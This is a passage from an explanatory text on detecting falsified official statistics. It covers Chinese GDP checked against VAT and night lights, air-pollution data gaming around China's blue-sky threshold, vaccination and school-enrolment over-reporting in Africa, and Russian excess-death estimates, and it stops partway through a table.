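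Some of the gap between the provincial and national totals could be innocent, since a company with factories in two provinces may be counted in both. But double counting can't easily explain why the provinces' total was 4 to 6 per cent below the national figure in the mid-1990s and rose above it only after 2003. The later gap came entirely from industry on the production side and mainly from investment on the spending side, while provincial and national consumption figures agreed almost exactly. This fits the incentives, as local governments reported investment project by project and nobody audited the reports, whereas the consumption figures came from household surveys.

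The same arithmetic works within a single sector. The NBS's survey of larger industrial companies leaves out small firms and the self-employed, so its total should be lower than industrial GDP, but in 2007 it was higher. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the NBS must have reduced the companies' figures before using them.

The NBS could make this correction because it had the same survey data as the provinces, along with economic censuses, customs records, vehicle registrations and data on land sales. But it published a corrected figure only for the national total, so the provincial data from those years are uncorrected. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the NBS didn't want to confront provincial leaders, who greatly outrank its head.

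The gap measures how much the NBS corrected, which may differ from how much the provinces exaggerated. Suppose true output is 100, the provinces report 105, and the NBS gets the right answer by dividing by 1.05. Some years later true output is 150, but the provinces are exaggerating more and report 170. Dividing by 1.05 now gives 162, which is 8 per cent too high. So the steady gap after 2006 doesn't show that provincial exaggeration was steady. When the correction is constant, the national figure grows exactly as fast as the provincial ones, and any increase in provincial exaggeration raises reported national growth.

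### Value-added tax as a second record

To find out whether the exaggeration had worsened, Hsieh and colleagues used value-added tax (VAT) records. Companies pay VAT on the difference between their sales and their purchases, which is close to what GDP measures. The rate on most industrial goods was 17 per cent until 2018. Evasion is difficult because, since 2005, a computer network has let tax officials compare what each seller declares with what the buyer declares. Local governments also had little reason to overstate VAT receipts, because three quarters went to the central government until 2016.

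The method assumes that VAT receipts from industry grow at the same rate as industry's true output. Between 2009 and 2016 the receipts grew by about 5.3 per cent a year, while official industrial GDP grew 3.4 percentage points faster. Industry makes up about a third of the economy, so replacing the official rate with the tax rate lowers annual GDP growth by about 1.1 points (3.4/3). Hsieh and colleagues then made the same adjustment for wholesale and retail trade. They also lowered their estimate of construction, because lower output with unchanged consumption and net exports implies less investment, and most construction counts as investment.

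| Estimate of GDP growth, 2010–16 | Average, % a year in current prices | Points below official |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 11.50 | – |
| VAT, industry only | 10.37 | 1.13 |
| VAT, industry and trade | 9.96 | 1.54 |
| VAT, industry, trade and construction | 9.65 | 1.85 |
| Statistical model without lights or tax data | 10.88 | 0.62 |

According to the fullest VAT adjustment, official real GDP was about 13 per cent too high by 2016. Hsieh and colleagues think the NBS's corrections were roughly right until 2007 or 2008. After that the provinces exaggerated more, but the NBS kept correcting by about the same amount. They attribute this to the NBS's weak position, since it doesn't control much of the underlying data. Xiong suggests that the NBS may also be reluctant to publish a figure far below the central government's announced target.

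The last row of the table comes from a separate method. Hsieh and colleagues estimated how provincial industrial output moved with electricity use, rail freight, trade and similar indicators before 2008, and used that relationship to predict later output. David Dollar, an economist who commented on the paper, thinks this approach is probably more defensible than the VAT one. The two methods disagree mainly about 2010 and 2011, when official growth was 3.3 points a year too high according to VAT and 0.4 points too low according to the other indicators. China had changed its VAT exemptions for exporters around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, which could have slowed receipts even if output didn't slow. Hsieh replied that exporters got their relief as rebates and that he had used receipts before rebates. But Dollar had named Shenzhen as a zone that exempted exporters outright, so the reply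 doesn't fully answer the objection. For 2012 to 2016 the two methods give similar estimates of the overstatement, 1.3 and 1.0 points, and Dollar considers about one point a year the solid finding.

Liaoning is a difficult case for the VAT method because its officials admitted falsifying fiscal revenue, which includes tax receipts. If they also inflated VAT, the method would understate how much they exaggerated GDP. It estimated that GDP for 2015 was about 9 per cent too high in Liaoning and 15 per cent too high in Inner Mongolia, while the later official reductions were 22 and 11 per cent. The method detected overstatement in both provinces, but its estimate was too low for Liaoning and too high for Inner Mongolia.

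Guangdong and Zhejiang, two large coastal provinces, showed almost no exaggeration. Dollar counts ten provinces in the north-east and the interior whose reported 2015 GDP was at least 5 per cent too high by both methods. Anyone training a model on provincial GDP has most reason to distrust the figures from those ten.

### Why night lights gave the opposite answer

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, also compared official figures with outside indicators, but concluded that China might be growing faster than it reported. They started with an index named after Li Keqiang, later China's premier. In 2007, as Liaoning's party chief, he said he preferred data on electricity, rail freight and bank lending to the official GDP figures. The index weights the three equally.

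Clark and colleagues used night lights to choose better weights. They assumed that errors in satellite readings are unrelated to errors in Chinese statistics. If that holds, an indicator that is a good predictor of growth in lights across provinces should also be a good predictor of true income growth. A regression on data for 2004 to 2013 gave coefficients of 0.153 for electricity, 0.035 for rail freight and 0.275 for bank loans. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 33, 8 and 59 per cent. In late 2015 rail freight was falling steeply while bank lending was still growing fast, so the new weights gave a growth estimate of 8.2 per cent, compared with the official 6.6 per cent.

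The regression gives only the relative weights, not how much GDP growth goes with a given rise in the index, so Clark and colleagues scaled the index to match official GDP growth from 2005 to 2012. Their most important assumption is that official growth was accurate over that period. If the official rate was two points too high in every one of those years, the scaled index would also run two points too high, and so would the estimate for 2015. They could find that growth had slowed less than the official figures showed, but not that those figures had been too high all along.

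Lombard Street Research, a consultancy, used its own price indexes to calculate growth of 2.9 per cent for late 2015. When Clark and colleagues scaled the consultancy's indicator to official GDP in their paper, it gave 6.8 per cent.

Hsieh and colleagues also fitted their statistical model to official figures, but only those from before 2008, when they believe the exaggeration was smaller. They left out bank loans, partly because statistical tests favoured dropping them and partly because lending changed in late 2008, when the government launched a huge stimulus and let local governments borrow far more, mostly for infrastructure. Each yuan of new lending after that probably corresponded to less output than before, so an index that relies heavily on loans would be too high.

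Clark and colleagues anticipate this objection and report that the weight on loans hardly changed when they used only the years up to 2008 or only those from 2010. But a new expressway has street lamps whether or not much traffic uses it, so lights and loans could rise together without much output. Their estimate also depends heavily on which indicators they include. Using the components of one bank's index without loans gave 4.3 per cent, and adding price indexes raised this to about 8.8 per cent.

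They suggest that official accounts may miss part of the growing service sector. Hsieh and colleagues found that corporate income tax from most services grew in line with official output, which is some evidence against such an omission, though tax records would not capture small businesses that pay no tax. On balance, the evidence for overstatement in the 2010s is stronger, at perhaps one percentage point a year. Overstatement is much less certain for the country as a whole than for provinces such as Liaoning.

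### Growth that varies too little

A government can also falsify the timing of growth while keeping the long-run average about right. If it overstates growth in a bad year and then understates it in a good one, the resulting series is too smooth. Neither an adding-up test nor a comparison of average growth rates would catch this. The economists Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu tested for it in 2016 with household spending diaries.

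American Economic Association's *Do Chinese government inflation data hold up to scrutiny?* (2016) explains the method. As families get richer they spend a smaller share of their money on food, a relationship known as an Engel curve. If families start to spend like richer people while official figures show no rise in their real income, the official price index has probably overstated inflation. In a simplified form, let $w$ be the food share, $C$ spending in yuan, $P$ the price level and $b$ the fall in the share for a given rise in real spending:

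$$\Delta w = -b\,(\Delta \ln C - \Delta \ln P), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \ln P = \Delta \ln C + \frac{\Delta w}{b}.$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.1, so that a 10 per cent rise in real spending lowers the food share by about one percentage point. If a family's spending in yuan stays the same but its food share drops by 0.9 points, prices must have fallen by about 9 per cent.

Nakamura and her colleagues estimate from Engel curves that prices fell by 8 or 9 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, while the official index was roughly flat, which would mean that real growth was higher than reported. For 2007 and 2008, the curves imply inflation of 15 to 20 per cent, against about 5 officially, which would mean that growth was lower than reported. A pig disease had caused a pork shortage, and pork prices rose by 87 per cent in a year. Higher food prices can raise the share of spending that goes to food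 even if families are no poorer, although the researchers found the same shift across many other kinds of spending.

They offer two explanations, political pressure for steady numbers and honest difficulty in measuring prices, and think the second more likely. Statisticians everywhere struggle to price products that keep changing, and a similar analysis found that the United States also overstated its inflation in the 1990s. A smoothness test therefore can't establish falsification on its own, but it can locate the problem. Eswar Prasad, in the discussion of the paper by Hsieh and colleagues, noted that Chinese growth fluctuates in current prices but is smooth in real terms, which suggests the problem is in the deflator. The VAT estimates can't be used to check this, because Hsieh and colleagues used the official deflators.

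### City figures against night lights

Prefecture-level cities, the level below provinces, have their own growth targets and GDP figures. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared the official GDP of 292 of these cities from 2011 to 2019 with GDP predicted from night lights. The cities overstated their growth by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year. A second comparison, based on the national GDP figure, gave the same average.

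That agreement is less independent than it seems, because the national figure may also be too high. The average also depends on the assumed elasticity, and the satellite sensors changed during the period, so the 2.3 points are only a rough estimate of the problem's size.

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether public scrutiny reduces exaggeration. After a city government began publishing on WeChat, China's main social media platform, its exaggeration fell by about 0.5 points on average, but this effect is only weakly significant. A version of the analysis meant to isolate cause and effect gives a fall of 3 points, which is hard to believe because it is more than the whole average exaggeration. The contrast between cities is more convincing. Exaggeration fell where residents often sued the government or commented on its message boards, and rose where they rarely did.

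### Reforms since 2019 and the cases of 2026

The NBS took over the calculation of provincial GDP starting with the 2019 figures, according to the government website gov.cn. Xinhua's *China to issue revised local GDP numbers under unified accounting* (2019) reported that the NBS would also revise earlier years. Provincial GDP for 2015 therefore exists in an old and a new version.

Under this system, provincial GDP figures should add up to roughly the national total, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to unify regional economic data calculation from early 2020*. One office now produces both the provincial and national figures, so a matching total is almost no evidence that the provinces are honest. The VAT test also needs rebuilding, because the government extended the tax to services by 2016 and changed the 17 per cent rate in 2018.

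The reform changed who calculates provincial GDP, but the inputs still come from companies and local offices. Since 2012 larger companies have entered their figures directly into a national database meant to bypass local officials, but local governments found ways around it. Ji reported in the South China Morning Post that national inspections covering 19 of the 31 provincial-level regions found fraud in various cities. Chen reports in *China's economic data again under the microscope* that inspectors in 2023 found falsified data in parts of Guizhou and interference by county governments in Shaanxi.

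Beijing has responded with tougher rules. In December 2023 the Communist Party wrote statistical fraud into its disciplinary code. In April 2024 the legislature received an amendment to the Statistics Law that increased legal accountability for fraud (Fortune, 2024), and it passed the amendment that September. Since 1 December 2026 companies that seriously falsify their returns have been publicly named for one to three years instead of one, and can apply to clear their names after a year instead of six months, according to 央视新闻's *国家统计局公布修订后的《统计严重失信企业信用管理办法》* (2026). The NBS's new five-year plan also promises action against officials who conceal figures or refuse to report them, as well as those who inflate them, as 王 (2026) reported in *《统计改革发展“十五五”规划》发布*.

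It is hard to tell whether reporting has improved. The most precise recent figure comes from *严查假数字背后的“假整改”* (张, 2026), a commentary in the party's own newspaper, the People's Daily. It says the industrial output reported for larger companies in Changtai, a district in the south-eastern province of Fujian, was wrong by 28.28 per cent for January to May 2026. Higher authorities had already ordered the area to stop falsifying data, but local officials had only pretended to comply. The commentary also describes a district of Nanjing that "bought" export figures from elsewhere to climb the rankings. Officials found these cases by looking for fraud, so the cases show that it continues but not how common it is.

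Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026) reports that the national audit found 21 provinces and municipalities had inflated their fiscal revenue by a combined 60 billion yuan in 2025. That is about half of 1 per cent of the roughly 12 trillion yuan that local governments collect each year, compared with a fifth in Liaoning a decade earlier. The lower share may reflect real progress, but auditors examine only part of the accounts, and Trivium China notes that they have flagged the same problems for years. The audit finding also concerns revenue rather than GDP, and nobody has yet repeated the work of Hsieh and colleagues on GDP for the years since the reform.

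## Pollution readings in China and vaccination counts in Africa

Many offices supply data for a province's GDP figure, so an economist who finds the figure too high can rarely tell where the excess came from. Administrative data can be easier to test because a government's or official's reward sometimes depends on a single number under a published rule. Chinese cities earned credit for every day on which their air pollution index stayed at or below 100. Poor countries earned 20 dollars for each additional child they reported as vaccinated. Researchers who knew these rules could predict where the false numbers would be and check there.

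### The blue-sky day

China began publishing a daily air pollution index for its major cities in 2000. The government called any day with an index of 100 or lower a "blue sky day" (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012, *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*). To qualify for a national "model city" award, a city needed at least 80 per cent blue-sky days in a year from 2003, and at least 85 per cent from 2007.

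The days also counted towards the grade that each city received for its environmental work, and mayors' promotions depended partly on such results. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula for 2006 to 2010. If $p$ is the share of blue-sky days, a city with automated monitors received

$$20 \times \frac{p - 0.30}{0.55}$$

points for any $p$ between 0.30 and 0.85, and the full 20 points above that. Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth a tenth of a point until the city reached about 310 days, and nothing afterwards. From 2001 to 2010 the average city reported 84.6 per cent.

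Cities calculated the index themselves. For each of three pollutants, a city averaged its stations' 24-hour mean readings and converted the result into an index number. The highest of the three became the city's index. PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, had the highest number on about 74 per cent of the days that failed. A PM10 concentration of 150 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) corresponds to an index of 100.

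The rules also made cheating easy because a city needed only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings to report a daily average. If PM10 was 120 µg/m³ for half the day and 200 for the other half, the true average was 160 and the day failed the standard. An official who discarded the worse half and blamed faulty equipment could report 120.

### Counting days on either side of the line

An official can turn a reading of 153 into a blue-sky day by lowering it slightly, and the difference is too small to see. If officials often do this, there will be too many days just below 150 and too few just above, which is the pattern a bunching test checks for.

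Suppose a city reports these PM10 averages over several years:

| PM10, µg/m³ | Days reported | Days expected |
|---|---|---|
| 131–135 | 66 | 64 |
| 136–140 | 59 | 61 |
| 141–145 | 58 | 58 |
| 146–150 | 80 | 55 |
| 151–155 | 28 | 52 |
| 156–160 | 50 | 49 |
| 161–165 | 45 | 46 |
| 166–170 | 43 | 43 |

The expected numbers come from a straight line through the six rows furthest from the cut-off. The city reported 25 more days than expected just below the cut-off and 24 fewer just above it, so officials seem to have moved about 24 days. About 51 per cent of the 108 days in the two middle rows should fall below the cut-off. That is 55 or 56 days, with a standard deviation of about 5, but the city reported 80. Chance would produce an imbalance that large less than once in 100,000 tries.

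Ghanem and Zhang used a more refined version that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. It estimates the height of the distribution immediately to the left of the cut-off, $f^-$, and immediately to the right, $f^+$, and takes the difference of their logarithms:

$$\theta = \ln f^+ - \ln f^-.$$

With the numbers in the table, $\theta$ is roughly $\ln(28/80)$, or −1.05. The expected numbers would give $\ln(52/55)$, or −0.06.

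A city can also get below 150 without falsifying its readings, for example by closing factories for a few days. BIV describes research on 189 Chinese cities whose pollution index ran about 4.8 per cent below its usual level during their annual political sessions, then rebounded. Such clean-ups produce a cluster of days below 150, but the distribution should have a smooth hump rather than a cliff at 150, because nobody can control air quality that precisely. A city that aims for 140 might get 130 on a windy day and 155 on a still one.

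The public index is unsuitable for testing sulphur dioxide readings, because one index point covers about three times as wide a range of concentrations above 100 as below it. An honest city would therefore have about three times as many days per index point just above 100 as just below, which could hide a good deal of cheating. The PM10 scale does not change at 100. Ghanem and Zhang avoided the problem by obtaining the confidential concentrations behind the index from the Chinese government's monitoring centre.

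### Which cities had a cliff at 150

About half of the cities had a suspicious gap in their PM10 readings for 2001 to 2010. A 2013 draft of the paper counts 61 cities (55 per cent) with a gap and 50 without. About 6 of the 111 should show a gap by chance alone at the 5 per cent significance level that Ghanem and Zhang used. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing had the gap, but Shanghai did not.

Ghanem and Zhang then moved the cut-off to 100 and 200 µg/m³, where rewards don't change, and the gap almost disappeared. This is the most persuasive part of the paper because it makes rounding an unlikely explanation. Clerks who preferred round numbers would have preferred 100 and 200 at least as much as 150.

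The test also flagged 26 cities for sulphur dioxide, even though that pollutant caused fewer than a tenth of the failed days and officials therefore had much less reason to alter its readings. Sulphur dioxide may have decided the index in some of these cities. The test may also raise more false alarms than its nominal 5 per cent, in which case some of the 61 are false alarms too.

To learn when the suspicious reports occurred, Ghanem and Zhang paired neighbouring cities in the same province and compared their reported pollution on days with the same weather. They included visibility, the distance at which an observer can make out a dark object, because haze reduces it and weather station staff have no stake in a city's pollution grade. Nine of the 13 pairs reported different pollution under matching conditions, mostly on clear days with little wind. On such days, wind has not dispersed the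 pollution, but residents can't easily see that a reading is too low. However, a coastal city may differ from its neighbour for natural reasons, and the comparison does not identify which city in a pair altered its numbers.

Neither test measures how many days were false. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that officials manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days, depending on the year. That would be 10 to 42 days in a year with 250 reported blue-sky days.

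Beijing also gained blue-sky days by changing which monitoring stations it counted, which no bunching test could detect. According to Dialogue Earth, the city shut its two most polluted stations in 2006 and began counting stations far outside the centre in 2008. Without these changes, the outlet reports, Beijing would have recorded about 71 fewer blue-sky days in 2010. Each station's readings could be accurate, so this is closer to choosing a flattering method than to falsification, but it does as much damage to a dataset that treats Beijing's 2005 and 2010 figures as comparable.

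A city could escape the test more simply by subtracting 50 µg/m³ from every reading, which would shift the whole distribution without creating a sharp drop. Ghanem and Zhang thought this unlikely, but evidence of broad under-reporting emerged once the central government changed how it collected the data.

### When the readings went straight to Beijing

In 2012 China began connecting its monitoring stations to a national network that sent readings to the central government and the public in real time. The government ordered 74 cities to join by 1 January 2013 and another 116 by 1 January 2014. The machines that measured PM10 stayed the same, but local bureaus could no longer look at the readings before passing them on.

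Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities that had data from before and after pollution monitoring was automated. For each station, they fitted separate trends to the reports before and after the switch, then measured the gap between the two trends on the day of the switch. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 µg/m³.

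They describe this as a 35 per cent increase, but they divide by the average after automation, 99.5 µg/m³. Another calculation in the 2020 version of the paper implies that stations reported about 84 µg/m³ on average before automation, which makes the rise about 42 per cent.

If the air had become dirtier that day, other instruments would have recorded it. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did the monitors at US diplomatic posts in five Chinese cities. The standard for valid data had also changed, from 12 hours of PM10 readings a day to 20, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this change alone could not explain the rise in reported pollution. Because the deadlines fell in winter, when Chinese pollution is at its worst, they also compared cities that joined in January 2013 with cities that had not yet joined. Reported pollution in the first group stayed roughly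 a quarter to a third higher over the following year.

After automation, the bunching of readings at the 150 cut-off disappeared. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 also had a statistically significant jump in readings, and in 12 the estimated jump was above 75 µg/m³. Many cities had therefore been doing more than adjusting readings near the cut-off.

Ghanem and Zhang found stronger evidence of a cliff in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer and dirtier ones. Both can be right, because the first study measures the cliff and the second measures the jump in readings when monitoring is automated. A city that subtracts a large amount from every reading has a big jump and no cliff, while one that alters only the readings between 150 and 155 has a cliff and hardly any jump. The jump matters more to a dataset builder because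 it affects the average.

The underreporting also creates a false trend. A model trained on Chinese PM10 readings from 2011 to 2016 would learn a sharp rise in pollution in early 2013, although satellites recorded no such rise. To correct the earlier readings, Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network on the data after automation to predict PM10 from satellite haze and weather. It explained 81 per cent of the variation. They then used it to estimate what stations should have reported before automation, and these estimates averaged 24.4 µg/m³ higher than the reported values. The correction assumes that haze and PM10 were related in the same way before 2012, but even an approximately corrected series is much better here than the original.

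People can still tamper with automated monitors on site. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of monitors, though they suspect this is rarer than the old misreporting. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked monitors' air inlets with cotton gauze, and in 2018 a court convicted 16 people in Linfen, a coal city, of interfering with monitors about a hundred times in a year.

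Hale (2021), in *Chinese Cities Are Under-Reporting Their Air Pollution Data, New Study Argues*, reported on research suggesting that the problem went beyond the few cases that were prosecuted. Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann compared hourly readings from government stations with those from US diplomatic monitors in five cities between 2015 and 2017. The government readings were lower more often than chance would explain, especially when the air was bad. A few hours of tampering on bad days would barely change a yearly average, so these findings are compatible with a large improvement after automation. Such tampering matters more for anyone training a model to predict pollution peaks.

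### Twenty dollars per child

In 2000 Gavi, an alliance that pools donors' money to vaccinate children in poor countries, began paying governments 20 dollars for each additional child they immunised. A child counted after receiving the third dose (DTP3) of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Gavi took the number from each government's own reports, so a government that overstated the number by 100,000 would receive an extra two million dollars.

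Those reports begin in clinics, where staff record the doses they give. District and regional offices add up the records, and the health ministry divides the total by its estimate of the number of infants. Either number can be wrong without any dishonesty. Suppose a district has 10,000 infants and vaccinates 7,000. If its clinics count some doses twice and report 8,400, and the ministry uses an old census to estimate that there are only 8,800 infants, official coverage is 95 per cent instead of 70.

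In *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, Lim and colleagues (2008) compared official vaccination coverage with household surveys for 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. The 51 countries that received payments from Gavi reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys indicated 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid $290 million, but would have paid about $150 million based on the survey numbers.

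The gaps were among the largest in Mali and Niger, where official coverage was close to 100 per cent but survey estimates were nearer 50, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). Eight of the paid countries understated their progress, so their errors were probably not cheating.

A gap between clinic counts and surveys does not by itself show that the payments caused it. Worldwide, official DTP3 coverage was 81 per cent in 1999, before the payments, and surveys put it at 69 per cent, a gap of 12 points. By 2006, after the payments had begun, the figures were 90 and 74 per cent, a gap of 16 points. Most of the gap must therefore have had other causes. Judging how much the payments added requires knowing what the surveys can and can't measure.

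### How a household survey works

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) began funding in 1984, are the main source of survey evidence in poorer countries. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* describes them as large, nationally representative surveys conducted in over 90 countries, roughly every five years.

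A survey of this kind usually starts from the census, which divides a country into small areas. Statisticians draw several hundred areas at random, giving bigger areas a proportionally bigger chance. A team visits each chosen area, lists its households and draws about 25 or 30 of them. If the country has $N$ households and area $a$ has $N_a$, and the survey draws $m$ areas and $k$ households in each, then the chance that any one household takes part is

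$$\frac{m N_a}{N} \times \frac{k}{N_a} = \frac{mk}{N}.$$

The size of the area cancels out of the calculation, so a family in a remote village has the same chance of being chosen as one in the capital. Interviewers then ask women aged 15 to 49 about their children. They copy vaccination dates from the child's card, or ask the mother if the card is missing.

A household survey is a stronger check than another set of clinic records would be, because a nurse who invents doses can't know which families the interviewers will visit. The survey finds vaccinated and unvaccinated children by the same method, so it needs no outside estimate of the number of infants, and an outdated census distorts the results much less. The interviewers' pay also doesn't depend on how many vaccinated children they find. However, the surveys are only partly independent, since national statistics offices usually help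 carry them out.

Surveys have errors too. If a survey samples 1,000 children of the right age and finds that 70 per cent have had the vaccine, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, allowing for similarities between neighbours. That is precise enough to detect a large overstatement like Niger's, but not a country that adds 3 points. Teams may leave out regions at war, and people without a fixed home are hard to sample. Five years between surveys is also a long wait for a health ministry that needs to know which district is running behind.

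In its reply to Lim and colleagues, Gavi argued that surveys show lower coverage than official counts perhaps because they depend on mothers remembering if, when and how often their children were vaccinated. A mother is probably more likely to forget one of three DTP doses than a single measles injection, so surveys may well understate DTP3 coverage. Gavi also said it had chosen official counts because it needed timely data and wanted to strengthen governments' own systems. It still suspended the payments while experts reviewed the evidence.

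### Measles as the unpaid comparison

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, found a way around the problem of memory. The same clinics that gave DTP3 also vaccinated against measles and sent their counts through the same offices, but Gavi paid nothing extra for measles. Let $D$ be the ratio of official to survey coverage for DTP3 and $M$ the same ratio for measles. The effect of the payments is then

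$$(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}) - (M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose the DTP3 ratio rises from 1.15 to 1.25 while the measles ratio stays at 1.10, so the effect is 0.10. If clinics had become worse at keeping records, both ratios would have risen. If mothers forget DTP doses, $D$ is too high in every year and the subtraction removes the error. Forgetfulness could explain the result only if it had worsened for DTP3 alone at about the time the payments started.

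The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* states that over-reporting of DTP3 rose after Gavi introduced the payments, while over-reporting of measles stayed constant. The resulting overestimate of DTP3 coverage was modest, at 5 per cent across 41 African countries, according to the Center's blog post *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*.

Across 71 more recent surveys, official coverage exceeded survey coverage by a median of 26 to 30 per cent for every vaccine examined, and DTP3 was no worse than the others. This fits with the modest size of the effect and does not contradict the finding, because the analysis compares levels and cannot detect a change around 2000. But it is a reason not to treat DTP3 as the only unreliable series and trust clinic counts for everything else.

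It is also unclear who, if anyone, was lying. Stephen Lim, who led the 2008 study, suggested that health centres might keep incomplete records or that health workers might feel pressure to meet their supervisors' targets. A nurse who records a dose she did not give has falsified a count, but the minister who sends the national total to Gavi may believe it is accurate.

### School enrolment after the end of fees

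Sandefur and Glassman argue that in education, schools misled the national government. Several African countries abolished primary school fees and replaced them with central government grants for each pupil. Head teachers who had collected fees from parents now received more money if they reported more pupils.

A study compared official school enrolment with household surveys in 21 African countries. Before countries abolished school fees, the official rate was about 2.4 percentage points above the survey rate. Afterwards, the gap grew by roughly 10 points. Kenya and Rwanda were among the worst cases. After Kenya ended fees in 2003, the education ministry's figures showed substantial growth in enrolment, while surveys showed little or none. Outside Africa, official figures were on average 0.8 points below the surveys.

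Kimenyi and Mwabu (2011), in *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?*, found that enrolment in private primary schools more than doubled after 2003, while net enrolment in government schools stagnated. Surveys count private pupils, but many private schools don't report to the ministry. This should have made Kenya's official figure lower than the survey figure, so official figures probably overstated enrolment in government schools by more than the gap between the two suggests.

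The evidence of falsification is still weaker for school enrolment than for vaccines. Official figures count the pupils who register, whereas surveys usually ask whether a child has been attending. Once registration is free, more parents may register children who then rarely attend, which would widen the gap between the two figures even if every register were accurate. An unannounced headcount could distinguish this from falsification, but household surveys alone can't. Whether or not the official number is falsified, it is a poor label for a model meant to predict how many children are in school.

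### What each change of rule can measure

All four studies compare a time when falsifying data was rewarded or easy with a time when it was not. Ordinary error doesn't explain the difference, because a broken sensor or a careless clerk is just as likely to be wrong at either time. The studies measure different quantities, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | What could mislead it |
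|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanem and Zhang | The reward, at 150 µg/m³ | Weather and polluters on either side | Officials lowering every reading equally |
| Greenstone and colleagues | Who could alter reports | The PM10 instruments and the air | Tampering at the monitor that continued |
| Sandefur and Glassman, vaccines | Payment for DTP3 only | The clinics, and the measles counts | Another change affecting only DTP3 |
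| Sandefur and Glassman, schools | Funding per pupil | The survey questions | More registered pupils who don't attend |

Comparing a station's pollution reports before and after automation measures nearly all of the earlier error, because the automated reports were close to the truth. If the reports jump by 35 µg/m³ after automation, the earlier ones were about 35 µg/m³ too low. The vaccine payments show only the error they added to counts that were already too high, so correcting for that 5 per cent would leave most of the problem in place. A bunching test detects days that officials moved across one threshold but misses manipulation elsewhere.

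Automation is the only one of these changes that fixed the data. The figures became less accurate when Gavi started paying and governments abolished fees, and only an outside survey could reveal this.

### The end of US funding for the surveys

The US government terminated the DHS programme on 24 February 2025, according to PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025). Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that this cancelled a $236.8 million contract with the American company ICF for 2024 to 2029 and halted over two dozen active surveys.

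The DHS Program survived in a smaller form. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation committed 39 million dollars over three years, becoming the largest donor, according to Devex. That is about 13 million a year, compared with some 47 million under the cancelled contract, though host countries and other donors also pay for individual surveys. The program's *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) announced that new surveys were under way and that the old datasets remained free. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*, written later in 2026, reported 15 surveys in progress. Madeleine Short Fabic of ICF told PRB's audience: "Funding is slowing. Gaps remain." Countries that had never relied on American money carried on without interruption, while others were still looking for funds.

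The loss of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) affects some countries more than others. Abdel Ghany (2026), in *Written evidence* to a committee of the British parliament, notes that for 86 countries the DHS were the only source of data for annual estimates of child or adult mortality. Where no survey takes place, the health ministry will still publish its clinic counts every year, but international agencies will have less data to correct them with. Benchmarks that take their answers from these surveys will also become more out of date. Governments will still have an incentive to over-report, and those that expect no survey for ten years will have less fear of being caught than those that expect one within a year.

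## Russian death counts and wartime GDP

Russia's own statistics gave reason to doubt its official COVID-19 death toll. The government announced daily deaths from the disease, while the state statistics agency, Rosstat, kept publishing deaths from all causes, which had risen far more than the announced toll could explain. Later checks also suggest that the toll was too low. The economic growth Russia has reported since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 is harder to assess, because economists have tried several methods and got conflicting answers.

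### Deaths registered minus deaths expected

Excess deaths are the deaths registered in a period minus the number expected from earlier years. Estimating them doesn't require deciding who died of COVID-19, a judgment that depends on how many people a country tests and how its doctors fill in death certificates.

The difficult part is the expected number. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, gathered death registrations from 103 countries and territories and fitted the same simple model to each:

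$$D_{t,Y} = \alpha_t + \beta Y + \varepsilon.$$

Here $D_{t,Y}$ is the number of deaths in month $t$ of year $Y$, $\alpha_t$ is a separate constant for each month that allows for the winter peak, $\beta$ is a steady yearly change and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They estimated the model on 2015 to 2019 and extended it to 2020. The excess is registered deaths minus this baseline, summed over the months.

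The yearly change matters a lot for Russia, where deaths had been falling. Karlinsky and Kobak estimated that each month had about 2,346 fewer deaths than the same month a year earlier. Their five-year average is centered on 2017, so by 2020 the baseline was about 7,000 deaths a month below that average, or 84,000 over the year. Comparing 2020 with the average would undercount excess deaths by that amount.

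Rosstat registered 2,124,479 deaths in 2020. Kobak's *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives both the number expected from the trend and the forecast Rosstat made in 2019. According to The Moscow Times (2021), the daily announcements of regional task forces added up to 57,019 COVID-19 deaths for the year.

| Basis for expected deaths in 2020 | Expected, millions | Excess | Excess ÷ announced toll |
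|---|---|---|---|
| Trend of 2015–19 | 1.766 | 358,000 | 6.3 |
| Rosstat's forecast | 1.789 | 335,000 | 5.9 |
| Same number as in 2019 | 1.801 | 324,000 | 5.7 |
| Average of 2015–19 | about 1.850 | about 274,000 | 4.8 |

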